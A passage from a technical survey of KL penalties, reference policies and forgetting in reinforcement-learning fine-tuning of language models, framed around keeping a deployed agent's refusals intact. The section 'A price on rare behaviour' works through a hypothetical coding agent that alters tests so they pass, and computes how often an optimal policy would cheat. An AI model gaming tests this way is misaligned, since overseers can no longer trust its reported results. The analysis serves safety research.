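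Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) give the clearest comparison of inputs in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. They fine-tuned game-playing and robotic agents with two penalties that use the same divergence, KL(reference‖new), on different states. Kickstarting averages the divergence over states the learning agent visits, while behaviour cloning averages it over stored states from the reference policy's own training. The penalty developers commonly use when training language models by reinforcement learning resembles kickstarting, because they compute it on text the learning model has just written.

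Wołczyk and colleagues studied agents that are already good at the later parts of a task but first have to get through the early parts. While such an agent trains on the early parts, it doesn't practise the later skills, and it can lose them before it reaches the parts that need them.

In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player moves through rooms full of traps, the reference model was trained from Room 7 onwards. Fine-tuning then started from the first room. The agent's success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably, began to recover when the agent reached that room after about 20 million steps, and never returned to the reference model's level. When fine-tuning included behaviour cloning or elastic weight consolidation, the success rate stayed close to that level throughout.

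A simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall. The reference model could do only the last two. Ordinary fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch, but with behaviour cloning the arm completed all four steps in 80% of attempts. On the wall task, a little forgetting was enough to ruin the skill. After 100,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the agent still gave high probability to some of the right actions, but its success rate was already zero.

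Kickstarting failed completely in both of these settings. It held the agent close to the reference in the early stages, where the reference had never trained and had no useful behaviour to copy. It also did not constrain the agent's behaviour in the later stages until the agent reached them.

In NetHack, a game of exploring a randomly generated dungeon, kickstarting worked best. The reference had learned by imitating a rule-based program and scored about 5,000 points. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse. Kickstarting raised the score to over 10,000, behaviour cloning came second, and elastic weight consolidation did poorly. The reference already played reasonably in the states the agent met first, so staying close to it there did no harm. As the agent got deeper into the dungeon, the two models were compared on the deeper states it reached.

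Even in NetHack, kickstarting had trouble preserving one skill. The dungeon has a branch of box-pushing puzzles that bring no immediate reward but unlock useful equipment. The agent did not reach them early in fine-tuning, so the penalty did not cover them. Its performance on the puzzles suffered, although its overall score was the best of any method. Behaviour cloning kept training the agent on the puzzles from stored play. A deployed agent's refusals are similar to the puzzles, because harmful requests are rare and refusing them earns no reward on its ordinary tasks. A penalty computed on the agent's own work could leave refusals unprotected while every routine measure improved.

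The study evaluated forgetting only by its effect on the task being learned, and its networks had fewer than a billion weights. Wołczyk and colleagues also warn that it may be hard to identify the states in which a policy should stay the same, and that these methods limit an agent wherever the reference was poor.

### Five tasks in a row for a vision-language model

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, looked for the same mismatch in models that answer questions about images. Earlier studies had reported that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on given answers. Luo and colleagues suspected that the tests had been too old or too uniform, and assembled a new benchmark of five tasks:

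- answering questions about medical images, on symptoms and surgery
- finding the only shortest path across a grid with holes
- solving geometry problems
- solving visual puzzles, after practice on jigsaws
- reading financial charts

They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion weights on the tasks in this order. One method was GRPO, which samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They ran it on the two smaller models with and without a KL penalty computed on the current task. Another was GSPO, a variant that adjusts the probability of whole answers instead of single tokens. The table compares the average accuracy across tasks, measured just after the model learned each one, with the average at the end of training.

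| Model | Method | Just after learning | At the end | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | GRPO | 55.9% | 44.3% | 11.6 |
| 2 billion | GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8% | 42.3% | 6.5 |
| 2 billion | GSPO | 64.7% | 49.9% | 14.8 |
| 4 billion | GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| 4 billion | GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| 4 billion | GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| 8 billion | GRPO | 66.1% | 56.6% | 9.5 |
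| 8 billion | GSPO | 69.4% | 55.6% | 13.8 |

Reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, which lost between 20 and 22 points, but it still forgot a great deal. The KL penalty did not stop the forgetting, and it slowed learning in both models. It raised final accuracy by 3.7 points in the 4-billion-parameter model and lowered it by 2.0 in the 2-billion-parameter model, so Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty brings no consistent gain.

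Their figures also show that the penalty reduced the average loss from forgetting by about two-fifths in both models. The smaller model probably forgot less partly because it had less to lose, since it reached 25.9% on the grid task with the penalty, compared with 54.8% without it.

The larger model's results on the same task are more favourable. After geometry training without the penalty, its accuracy at finding paths fell from 46.1% to 11.0%. With the penalty, it fell only from 53.9% to 46.5%. Comparing the old and new models on geometry problems therefore protected path-finding quite well, even though the two tasks look unrelated. In the 2-billion model, path-finding fell from 25.9% to 7.9% despite the same comparison. It seems hard to judge in advance which inputs are close enough to a task to protect it. Luo and colleagues report only one penalty strength, 0.04, so another value might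 have given a better balance.

They attribute the failure to the choice of data, because the penalty limits change on the current task and forgetting is change on earlier ones. Other researchers have found that the KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting well, which would make the choice of data less important.

### How much reward the old task can lose

Luo and colleagues support their explanation with a bound on forgetting. Suppose that a model has finished an old task and then trains on something else. The change in its average reward on the old task satisfies

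|old reward − new reward| ≤ B · √( (H/2) · K )

B is the reward range, the largest possible difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, B is 1. H is the response length in tokens. K is the mean KL(old‖new) per token over responses the old model writes to the old task's prompts.

The proof has three steps. First, for any prompt, the difference in average reward is at most B times the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of responses. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. Finally, the KL divergence over a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, or H times their mean.

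The bound depends heavily on response length. With a KL divergence of 0.0001 per token, it is 0.22 B for responses of 1,000 tokens and 0.71 B for responses of 10,000. At 20,000 tokens it equals B and no longer rules anything out. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.05 B at 10,000 tokens, the developer would have to keep the divergence below 0.0000005 per token. The true loss can be far smaller than the bound, since many changes in wording do not affect the reward. But an agent may write very long responses, for which a per-token divergence that looks negligible does not guarantee much.

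The bound does not include the divergence on the new task, so a developer cannot guarantee old behaviour by measuring KL on new data. To cover refusals, the developer can treat a safety test as the old task and give a reward of 1 for each correct response. The bound then limits how far the average score can fall on prompts drawn from the same source as the test. It does not apply to other kinds of harmful request, and the average may fall only slightly even if the model fails completely on a few prompts.

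### Continual Policy Optimization

Measuring K requires old prompts, but Luo and colleagues wanted a method that works without them. Continual Policy Optimization replaces the divergence on old data with a penalty on weight changes, using the same Fisher approximation as elastic weight consolidation. It uses the distance each weight moves while the model learns a task as a rough substitute for calculating the Fisher information, because under simplifying assumptions the weights with high Fisher values for that task tend to move furthest.

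After each task, the method ranks the weights in each block by how much they changed. It adds the top 2.5% to a protected set, or the top 10% in the 2-billion-parameter model. During later tasks, it penalizes only the protected weights, based on their average absolute change since the end of the previous task.

Luo and colleagues added this penalty to GSPO. In the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models, it cut the average loss to 2.4 and 1.8 points and raised final accuracy to 67.3% and 67.5%, more than 11 points above GSPO alone. The models learned new tasks about as well as without it. The penalty helped the 2-billion-parameter model less, leaving an average loss of 11.5 points. In the two larger models, the divergence on earlier tasks was much lower with the penalty than without it.

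Two variations on the 4-billion model show that the result depends on both which weights are protected and how changes to them are penalized. Protecting the same number of weights at random gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, hardly better than the 55.9% of GSPO alone. Protecting the weights the method selects, but penalizing the square of each change, gave 57.4%. A squared penalty hardly resists small changes, and many of them can add up. The method instead penalizes the absolute change, which pulls just as hard on a small change as on a large one. Most protected weights therefore stay almost exactly where they were, and the method comes close to freezing a small, well-chosen part of the network. The Fisher approximation leads naturally to a squared penalty, so it cannot by itself explain why the method works so well.

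Like Synaptic Intelligence, the method can miss important weights that reached their values before the developer began tracking them. To protect refusals this way, a developer would have to compare the model's weights from before and after safety training.

Luo and colleagues also used 11 benchmark scores to check abilities that the five tasks did not cover. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.5% before training, 50.9% after GSPO and 64.3% after Continual Policy Optimization. But on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, its accuracy fell from 68.2% to 59.9% with GSPO alone and to 49.4% with Continual Policy Optimization. None of the benchmarks measured refusals.

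## KL penalties toward a reference policy in reinforcement learning

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often add an output penalty that ties it to a frozen copy of itself. The model writes a response y to each prompt, a reward r(y) scores it, and training maximizes

average reward − β · KL(new‖reference)

The average is over responses that the learning model generates. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, as λ does in continual learning. To estimate the divergence, the developer computes the log-probability of each response under both models and subtracts the reference's value from the learning model's. In effect, the reward for each response becomes r(y) − β · ln(new(y)/reference(y)), so the model receives less reward for responses that the reference would have been unlikely to generate.

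### From melodies to human feedback

The KL penalty began as a way to keep reinforcement learning from overwriting earlier training. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a network trained on real melodies to predict the next note. The tunes it generated lacked overall structure, so they rewarded a copy of the network for following rules of music theory and penalized its KL divergence from the frozen original. The rules covered only part of what makes a good melody, so the copy also had to keep what it had learned from the data. Listeners found its tunes more pleasing than the original network's.

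Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They used people's comparisons of text samples to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which sample people would prefer. They then trained GPT-2 to write text that the reward model scored highly. The penalty kept GPT-2's text varied, coherent and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores were reliable. Without the penalty, a model trained to sound positive wrote strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily".

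Ziegler and colleagues set the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. For other tasks they chose a target for the KL divergence, and a controller raised or lowered β by up to 2% per step to reach it. The target resembles a drift bound, but it holds only on average and for the training prompts.

A programming error during this work shows how little the penalty may protect. The error reversed the reward, but the penalty still favoured natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "maximally bad output" rather than gibberish. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not stop its content from changing completely.

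### What each direction of KL punishes

Researchers call KL(reference‖new) the forward KL and KL(new‖reference) the reverse KL. Learning without Forgetting uses the forward direction, and training from human feedback uses the reverse.

| | Learning without Forgetting | Penalty in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Images from the new task | Prompts from the new task |
| Outputs compared | The probabilities of all the old labels | Responses that the learning model writes |
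| Direction | KL(reference‖new) | KL(new‖reference) |
| Punishes most | Dropping something the reference did | Starting something the reference almost never did |

Suppose a reference model answers 1% of requests with a clarifying question, and the new model never does but is otherwise unchanged. The reverse KL is only 0.01, while the forward KL is infinite. The reverse KL is the larger of the two when the new model starts to do what the reference almost never did, as in the earlier example of requests that the reference nearly always refused.

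A reverse KL penalty is therefore better at discouraging new misconduct than at preserving good habits that the reference showed only occasionally. Sampling has the same bias, because the learning model's own responses contain its new habits but not the ones it has lost.

### The policy that maximizes the objective

The objective has an exact solution. Define a policy π* by multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by a constant Z that makes the results add up to one:

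π*(y) = reference(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · [ln π*(y) − ln reference(y) + ln Z]

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

average reward − β · KL(new‖reference) = β · ln Z − β · KL(new‖π*)

Training cannot change Z. The last divergence is zero when the new policy equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states.

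In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Elastic weight consolidation also treats the old model as a prior, but over weights instead of responses. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring response, even if the reward perfectly measures what people want.

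At the optimum, two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses this property to show that, if responses are grouped into classes of equal reward, optimization changes how often each class occurs but not the relative probabilities of responses within it. In theory, the penalty thus preserves everything that doesn't affect the reward. A real network only approximates this, because the same weights produce all its responses and the objective covers only the training prompts.

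### A price on rare behaviour

Consider a coding agent facing a task it cannot solve. It usually fails honestly and earns 0, but with probability 0.001 it alters the tests so that they pass, which earns 1. Under the optimal policy, the probability of cheating is

0.001 · exp(1/β) / (0.001 · exp(1/β) + 0.999)

When β is 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,000 and the agent cheats 96% of the time. Raising β to 0.5 lowers exp(1/β) to about 7.4 and the cheating rate to about 0.7%. The table also includes other values of β and a reference policy that cheats less often, once in a million attempts.

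| β | Reference cheats with probability 0.001 | Reference cheats with probability 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.000003 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.000007 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.00015 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | more than 0.99999 | 0.998 |

The penalty thus discourages rare bad behaviour but does not forbid it. With β at 0.1 and the first reference, the optimal policy gains about 0.96 in average reward and incurs a penalty of 0.64, so cheating is worthwhile. The penalty grows only logarithmically as the behaviour becomes rarer under the reference. The optimal policy cheats more often than not when β falls below 0.145 for the first reference and 0.072 for the second, so halving β cancels the benefit of a reference that is a thousand times more reliable.

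The KL penalty can be infinite only if the reference policy gives some response a probability of exactly zero. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* notes that the divergence is then finite only if the new policy also gives that response zero probability. But language models normally give every token some probability, however small. Korbak and colleagues describe an alternative, a hard constraint that sets the probability of every forbidden output to zero and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. A developer can approximate this by discarding forbidden outputs and sampling again, but needs a reliable way to recognize them.

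If the reward function detects cheating and assigns it −1, the same formula predicts that cheating will be far rarer than in the reference policy. Training may stop well short of the optimum the formula describes, because the agent has to try a behaviour before a reward can reinforce it, and a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses may never appear in a short run. An agent that keeps learning from millions of users has many more chances to find it.

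The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward, because only r/β enters the formula. GRPO, the algorithm that Luo and colleagues tested with and without a penalty, divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. If one response in 16 earns 1 and the rest earn 0, this division raises the successful response's advantage over the average from 0.94 to 3.9. GRPO can therefore reinforce a rare trick that works more strongly than the simple formula suggests.

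### *RL's Razor*: forgetting and distance on the new task

Two research groups reached seemingly different answers on whether a KL penalty also reduces forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a language model with three billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and used no KL penalty with either. Because the balance of learning and forgetting depends on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As the new skill improved, scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. A robot-control model showed the same difference.

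To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a test small enough to train hundreds of networks. Each network first learned to classify digits and clothing. It then trained only on telling even digits from odd ones, with any even label counting as correct for an even digit. Many different sets of output probabilities could therefore solve the task perfectly. They measured how far each network's accuracy on clothing fell and tested which kind of change to the network best predicted the drop.

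| Change measured | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weight change, scaled by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Plain weight change (sum of absolute values) | 0.34 |

When plotted against forward KL, the networks fell on nearly the same curve whether they had trained by supervised or reinforcement learning. The fit was looser for the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Fisher-weighted distance performed poorly, although Batra and colleagues made accurate predictions using Fisher information. One possible reason is that some networks in the small test moved too far for a quadratic approximation to hold.

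Shenfeld and colleagues then chose the correct training labels closest to the original network's outputs. Supervised learning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning in this test therefore came from the solution it found.

They attribute the advantage to on-policy data, meaning responses that the model generates during training. Suppose the reference gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.1, and wrong answers otherwise. Rewarding correct samples tends to preserve the three-to-one ratio between the two correct answers, giving them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The resulting reverse KL of 0.92 is the lowest possible for a policy that is always correct. Training on a supervised dataset containing only the second answer would lead to a reverse KL of 2.3.

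Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward converges to the closest perfect policy, under simplifying assumptions that neural networks do not generally meet. This policy is also the limit of the optimum π* as β approaches zero. On-policy training alone can thus have much the same effect as a very weak KL penalty. But if cheating is the only way to earn the reward, the closest perfect policy also cheats.

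### *Retaining by Doing*: the penalty switched on and off

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the explicit penalty directly. They trained Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion weights, each on one of three tasks: following instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or solving Countdown arithmetic puzzles. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, a mathematics benchmark, and two safety tests. For the two larger models, the table shows the gain on the new task and the average drop on the rest, in percentage points. GRPO here includes a KL penalty with β = 0.05.

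| Model | New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
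| Qwen, 7 billion | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, the balance of gain and drop stayed about the same except in Llama models learning to follow instructions. They also tried REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that does not compare each response with others in a group. It usually learned less than GRPO but forgot roughly as little on two of the three tasks. They concluded that most of the protection comes from on-policy data rather than the penalty or the details of the algorithm.

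Forgetting also depends on how recently the model generated its training data. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but the model forgot little or nothing when it wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. The severe forgetting is surprising given *RL's Razor*, because training on correct samples from the original model should move it towards the closest perfect policy. But Chen and colleagues collected only five responses per prompt and kept the correct ones, so the model may have overfitted to those texts.

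The result also contradicts the common intuition that supervised fine-tuning should forget less than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The intuition arises because supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL from its training data to the model, which penalizes the model for leaving out anything in the target, whereas reinforcement learning with the penalty minimizes the reverse KL from the model to π*.

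Chen and colleagues compared forgetting under the forward and reverse KL, using bell curves to represent old and new knowledge. A single-curve model lost slightly less of the old knowledge with the forward KL. A two-curve model lost 12% of its overlap with the old knowledge under the forward KL, but under the reverse KL it could learn the new task by moving one curve and leaving the other almost untouched. They consider the two-curve case more realistic because a language model has many distinct ways of responding. The reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new task was far enough from anything the model already did.

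### KL as a measurement and as a penalty

Much of the disagreement disappears when measuring the KL divergence is separated from penalizing it. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far models had moved without a penalty and found that those that moved less forgot less. Chen and colleagues added a penalty to on-policy training that already kept models close to their starting point, so the penalty had little to improve. Both findings come from training on one new task at a time. When Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a sequence of five tasks, the models forgot much more.

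Studies still disagree about how well forward KL predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the two across tasks, training methods and their smaller models, which corresponds to a linear fit with an R² of about 0.27. Reinforcement learning had the lowest divergences and the least forgetting, but among the supervised methods a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Pooling the tasks may weaken the correlation, because typical divergences differed greatly between tasks.

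This variation makes it hard to set any fixed limit on drift. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14.0 points on other tasks after supervised training on its own general-knowledge answers, with a KL divergence of 3.0. After the model learned Countdown with GRPO, its divergence was 34.9, but it lost only 0.9 points. A limit of 10 would have rejected only the second run, which caused far less forgetting. Evaluators would need to calibrate the limit for each kind of task and test the protected behaviour directly. Even the average drops in this study could hide a loss of refusals, because they combine the safety tests with others.

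A developer can also measure the divergence without penalizing it, and stop training when it reaches a threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping early. At the same divergence, the penalty raised the reward model's score but did not improve the quality that the score was supposed to measure.

### Why reasoning models dropped the penalty

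In 2025, many developers of reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer, removed the KL term. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that training from human feedback should adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model. A reasoning model has to change a great deal to learn to reason at length, so its developers considered the KL term unnecessary.

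*DAPO* also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. This largely removes another reason for the penalty, which was to keep the model's text within the range that a reward model could score accurately. A model with 32 billion weights trained this way scored 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for basic GRPO. But the published breakdown attributes the gain to other changes, such as how the algorithm treats very long answers, and does not isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

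*UloRL* (2025) removed the KL term for training on very long answers, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used *DAPO*'s objective as its default. *GLM-5* (2026) dropped the term for the Chinese model of the same name "to accelerate RL improvement". These reasons apply less well to a deployed agent that learns from its users, because users' reactions are harder to verify than answers to mathematics problems and the developer wants tested behaviour to stay the same.

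### Practice in 2026

In 2026 the penalty plays a smaller role than it did in early reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert reports that the recipes for Moonshot's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. In his group's work on TMax, an agent that operates a computer's command line, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero. Some developers still use a small fixed penalty, and an open-source training library that Lambert cites sets β to 0.05. Even without a penalty, developers commonly plot the KL divergence during training, because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

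Developers of agents now worry more about drift from the model that generated the training data. An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and its weights can change before it finishes. The software that generates text also computes slightly different probabilities than the software that trains the model. When these probabilities differ too much, training can become unstable. Lambert reports that in TMax these problems grew with more than ten turns and did not appear with fewer than five. GLM-5's method ignores any token whose probability differs by more than a factor of two between the training and generating software.

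These limits do not anchor a model to an approved version, because the point of comparison moves as the model learns. *DAPO* and GLM-5 also stop rewarding increases in a token's probability once it is 28% higher than in the model that generated the sample. If the probability rose by that much after every fresh batch of samples, 28 batches could take it from 0.001 to nearly 1. *DAPO* raised the limit from the usual 20% so that unlikely tokens could become common more easily. A developer trying to preserve refusals would want to make some of those increases harder.

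*GLM-5* brings back a form of reference anchoring at the end of training. Its developers trained the model in stages, first on reasoning and later on general behaviour, and found that each new stage could erode skills from earlier ones. In the last stage, they use versions of the model saved at the end of earlier stages as teachers. The model writes responses to prompts from each teacher's own training set, and the reward for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the model's. Averaged over the model's samples, this reward equals −KL(new‖teacher), so raising it pulls the model back towards the teacher. Unlike a penalty computed only on the newest task, this reward compares the models on the old prompts, where the developers want to recover the earlier behaviour.

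## Fixed and updated references over a long run of training

A developer who keeps updating a deployed model can compare each new version with the first approved version or with the previous one. A fixed reference limits the total change, however many updates there are, while an updated reference limits only the change in each update. The updated reference leaves more room for learning but allows the model to drift.

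### How small steps add up

Suppose each update keeps the KL divergence from the previous version to at most 0.0002 on a given prompt. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two versions is at most √(0.0002/2), or 0.01. One update can therefore change the probability of a refusal by at most one percentage point.

The total variation distance between the first and last versions can be as large as the sum of the distances between successive versions. After 100 updates the limit on that sum is 1, the highest distance possible, so the guarantee no longer restricts how far the last version can be from the first. With a new version every five hours, as at Cursor, 100 updates take about three weeks.

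The actual drift depends on whether the updates push in the same direction. If a model refuses a doubtful request with probability 0.9, and every update uses its whole allowance to make refusal less likely, the probability falls to about 0.06 after 100 updates. If each update instead raises or lowers the probability at random, it typically ends between 0.83 and 0.95. An agent that learns from its users may be closer to the first case, because users complain about refusals more often than they ask for them.

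Adding up the divergences understates the drift, as in the earlier example of forty small updates. In the worse case they sum to 0.02, but KL(first‖last) is 2.2. For small changes, divergence grows with the square of the distance, so 100 equal steps in one direction produce about 10,000 times the divergence of a single step. If the developer had instead limited the divergence from the first version to 0.02, the refusal probability could not have fallen below about 0.83.

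### Recomputed targets in Learning without Forgetting

Learning without Forgetting updates its reference by recomputing its targets before each new task. The new targets include any errors on old tasks that the network has developed since learning them, which may help explain why Li and Hoiem's method fell behind joint training as tasks accumulated. A saved copy of the first network could have supplied fixed targets for the labels it was trained on, but it has no outputs for labels added later.

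In *Progress & Compress*, Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) trained on a much longer sequence of 50 alphabets from Omniglot, a handwritten character dataset. With Learning without Forgetting, the network retained the first alphabet very well for up to five tasks but lost much of it over the full sequence. They did not test fixed targets, so some of the loss may come from differences between the alphabets rather than from the moving reference. Oren and Wolf got good results over 40 tasks with a better-suited network, so recomputed targets do not always lead to severe forgetting.

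### Separate weight penalties or a single running one

Elastic weight consolidation originally used fixed references. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added a penalty for each finished task and kept the old ones. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, objected that this counts the early tasks more than once.

A network with a single weight w shows the problem. Let the losses on tasks A, B and C be ½w², ½(w − 1)² and ½(w − 2)², so the best compromise is w = 1. After task A the weight is 0. While the network learns task B, the penalty for leaving 0 stops the weight at 0.5, the best compromise between A and B. With separate penalties around 0 and 0.5, training on task C ends at 0.83, too close to A's solution, because 0.5 already reflects task A and the penalty around 0 counts it again.

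Huszár proposes a single penalty centred on the latest weights, with the Fisher values of all earlier tasks added together. In the example, this penalty is twice as strong and centred on 0.5, and training ends at exactly 1. The developer also needs to store only one set of old weights and one set of Fisher values, however many tasks there are.

The bias towards the earliest task that Huszár criticized could be useful for a deployed agent, because a developer may want the approved behaviour to take priority over what the agent learns later.

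Schwarz and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original method, adopted the single penalty and added a discount γ, slightly below 1:

F_total ← γ · F_total + F_new

With γ at 0.95, the first task's Fisher values are scaled down to about 8% of their original size by the fiftieth task. This discount lets the network gradually forget old tasks so that it can learn new ones. Schwarz and colleagues warn that moving the centre of the penalty also weakens the memory of older tasks, because no term ties the network to the weights it had when it learned them.

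In a test with a very small network on five tasks of shuffled digits, separate penalties preserved the first task better than the running penalty did. But when the network trained for a long time on each task, the separate penalties made it harder to retain the most recent tasks.

On Omniglot, the two versions preserved the first alphabet about equally well. The table shows average accuracy over all 50 alphabets after one and five passes through the sequence. In *Progress & Compress*, a separate network learns each new task without a penalty, and distillation then transfers the result into a main network under the running penalty.

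| Method | One pass | Five passes | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 26.2% | 60.7% | 0.2 million |
| Learning without Forgetting | 62.1% | 66.5% | 0.2 million |
| Separate weight penalties | 67.3% | 76.0% | 11.1 million |
| Running weight penalty | 70.0% | 79.2% | 0.4 million |
| *Progress & Compress* | 70.3% | 82.8% | 0.7 million |
| One network per alphabet | 88.3% | – | 5.7 million |

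After one pass, the gap between the two kinds of weight penalty is smaller than the variation between different orders of the alphabets. The running penalty leads after five passes, but old tasks return in that setting, so the network can relearn what it lost. A deployed agent may not get the chance to relearn how to handle rare situations.

Both versions impaired new learning when the tasks differed more. After training on other Atari games, a network with either penalty scored only about half as high on a new game as a fresh network did. Schwarz and colleagues attribute this to accumulating penalties, but their figures do not show the impairment growing. With separate penalties, the score was 55% of the fresh network's after one earlier game and 54% after five.

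### Copies of the policy at several timescales

A compromise between fixed and updated references is to keep several references that move at different speeds. *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath, 2019) connects the acting policy to a chain of seven hidden copies. KL penalties tie each copy to its neighbours in the chain and to its own state before the latest update. The penalty on a copy's own movement quadruples at each step down the chain, so the last copy changes extremely slowly. Information about new behaviour passes down the chain, while the slower copies pull the acting policy back towards its earlier behaviour.

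Kaplanis and colleagues compared policy consolidation with versions of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Some of these versions penalize the KL divergence from the policy as it stood before the current update, so the comparison directly tests an updated reference. In one experiment, the agent had to learn to move two simulated humanoids, one with larger legs than the other, and the task switched between them every million steps. No version of PPO learned both tasks. With policy consolidation, the agent kept improving on both, although nobody told it when the task changed.

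In a second experiment, simulated four-legged robots learned to wrestle by playing against their latest selves. Kaplanis and colleagues then matched each final agent against its earlier versions. PPO agents with a weak KL penalty lost to many of them, so they had forgotten how to beat opponents they could once beat. A strong penalty largely prevented this, but agents trained with it were worse than the policy-consolidation agents at every stage of training. The final policy-consolidation agents beat almost all their past selves and lost narrowly to only a few recent ones.

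Long memory mattered more than the number of networks. Cutting the chain from eight networks to four or two, while keeping the slowest timescale the same, did much less harm than making the slowest network change faster.

Policy consolidation does not preserve the approved model. When Kaplanis and colleagues let the hidden copies act, every copy's performance dropped soon after the task changed, even that of the slowest to update. The last copy also changes, so the whole chain can drift over a long enough run. The method compares the policies only in states that the acting policy currently visits, so it has the same gap in coverage that Wołczyk and colleagues found in kickstarting.

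### What a fixed reference fails to preserve

A fixed reference contains none of the skills a model gains after the reference was saved. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) shows that models lose many such skills even when they train on one unchanging set of problems. As a model changes, the answers it generates and the problems it can learn from change too. If it solves a problem in every attempt or in none, the algorithm has no difference in reward to learn from, so the problem drops out of training for a while.

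To isolate this effect, they collected the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and used them for supervised training of two copies of the model, one with the answers in their original order and one with the answers shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and task.

Unrecovered loss, their measure of forgetting, is the model's best success rate so far on each problem minus its current rate, averaged over problems. Attained gain is the best rate minus the starting rate. If a model's success rate on a problem starts at 20%, rises to 80% and ends at 50%, the attained gain is 60 percentage points and the unrecovered loss is 30. An ordinary accuracy score would show only the net gain of 30 points.

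Shen and colleagues then compared three kinds of reinforcement learning on competition mathematics and programming: without a penalty, with a reverse KL penalty toward the starting model (coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01), and with replay of successful answers. The replay method stores correct answers as the model finds them and trains the model to keep them likely, with a weight of 0.1. It favours problems that the model recently solved less often. The table gives results for two of the models without the KL penalty.

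| Model and task | Training | Correct on one try | Solved within 64 tries | Unrecovered loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion, mathematics | None | 23.7% | 77.3% | – |
| | Standard | 34.4% | 68.8% | 17.5 |
| | With replay | 41.3% | 75.5% | 4.5 |
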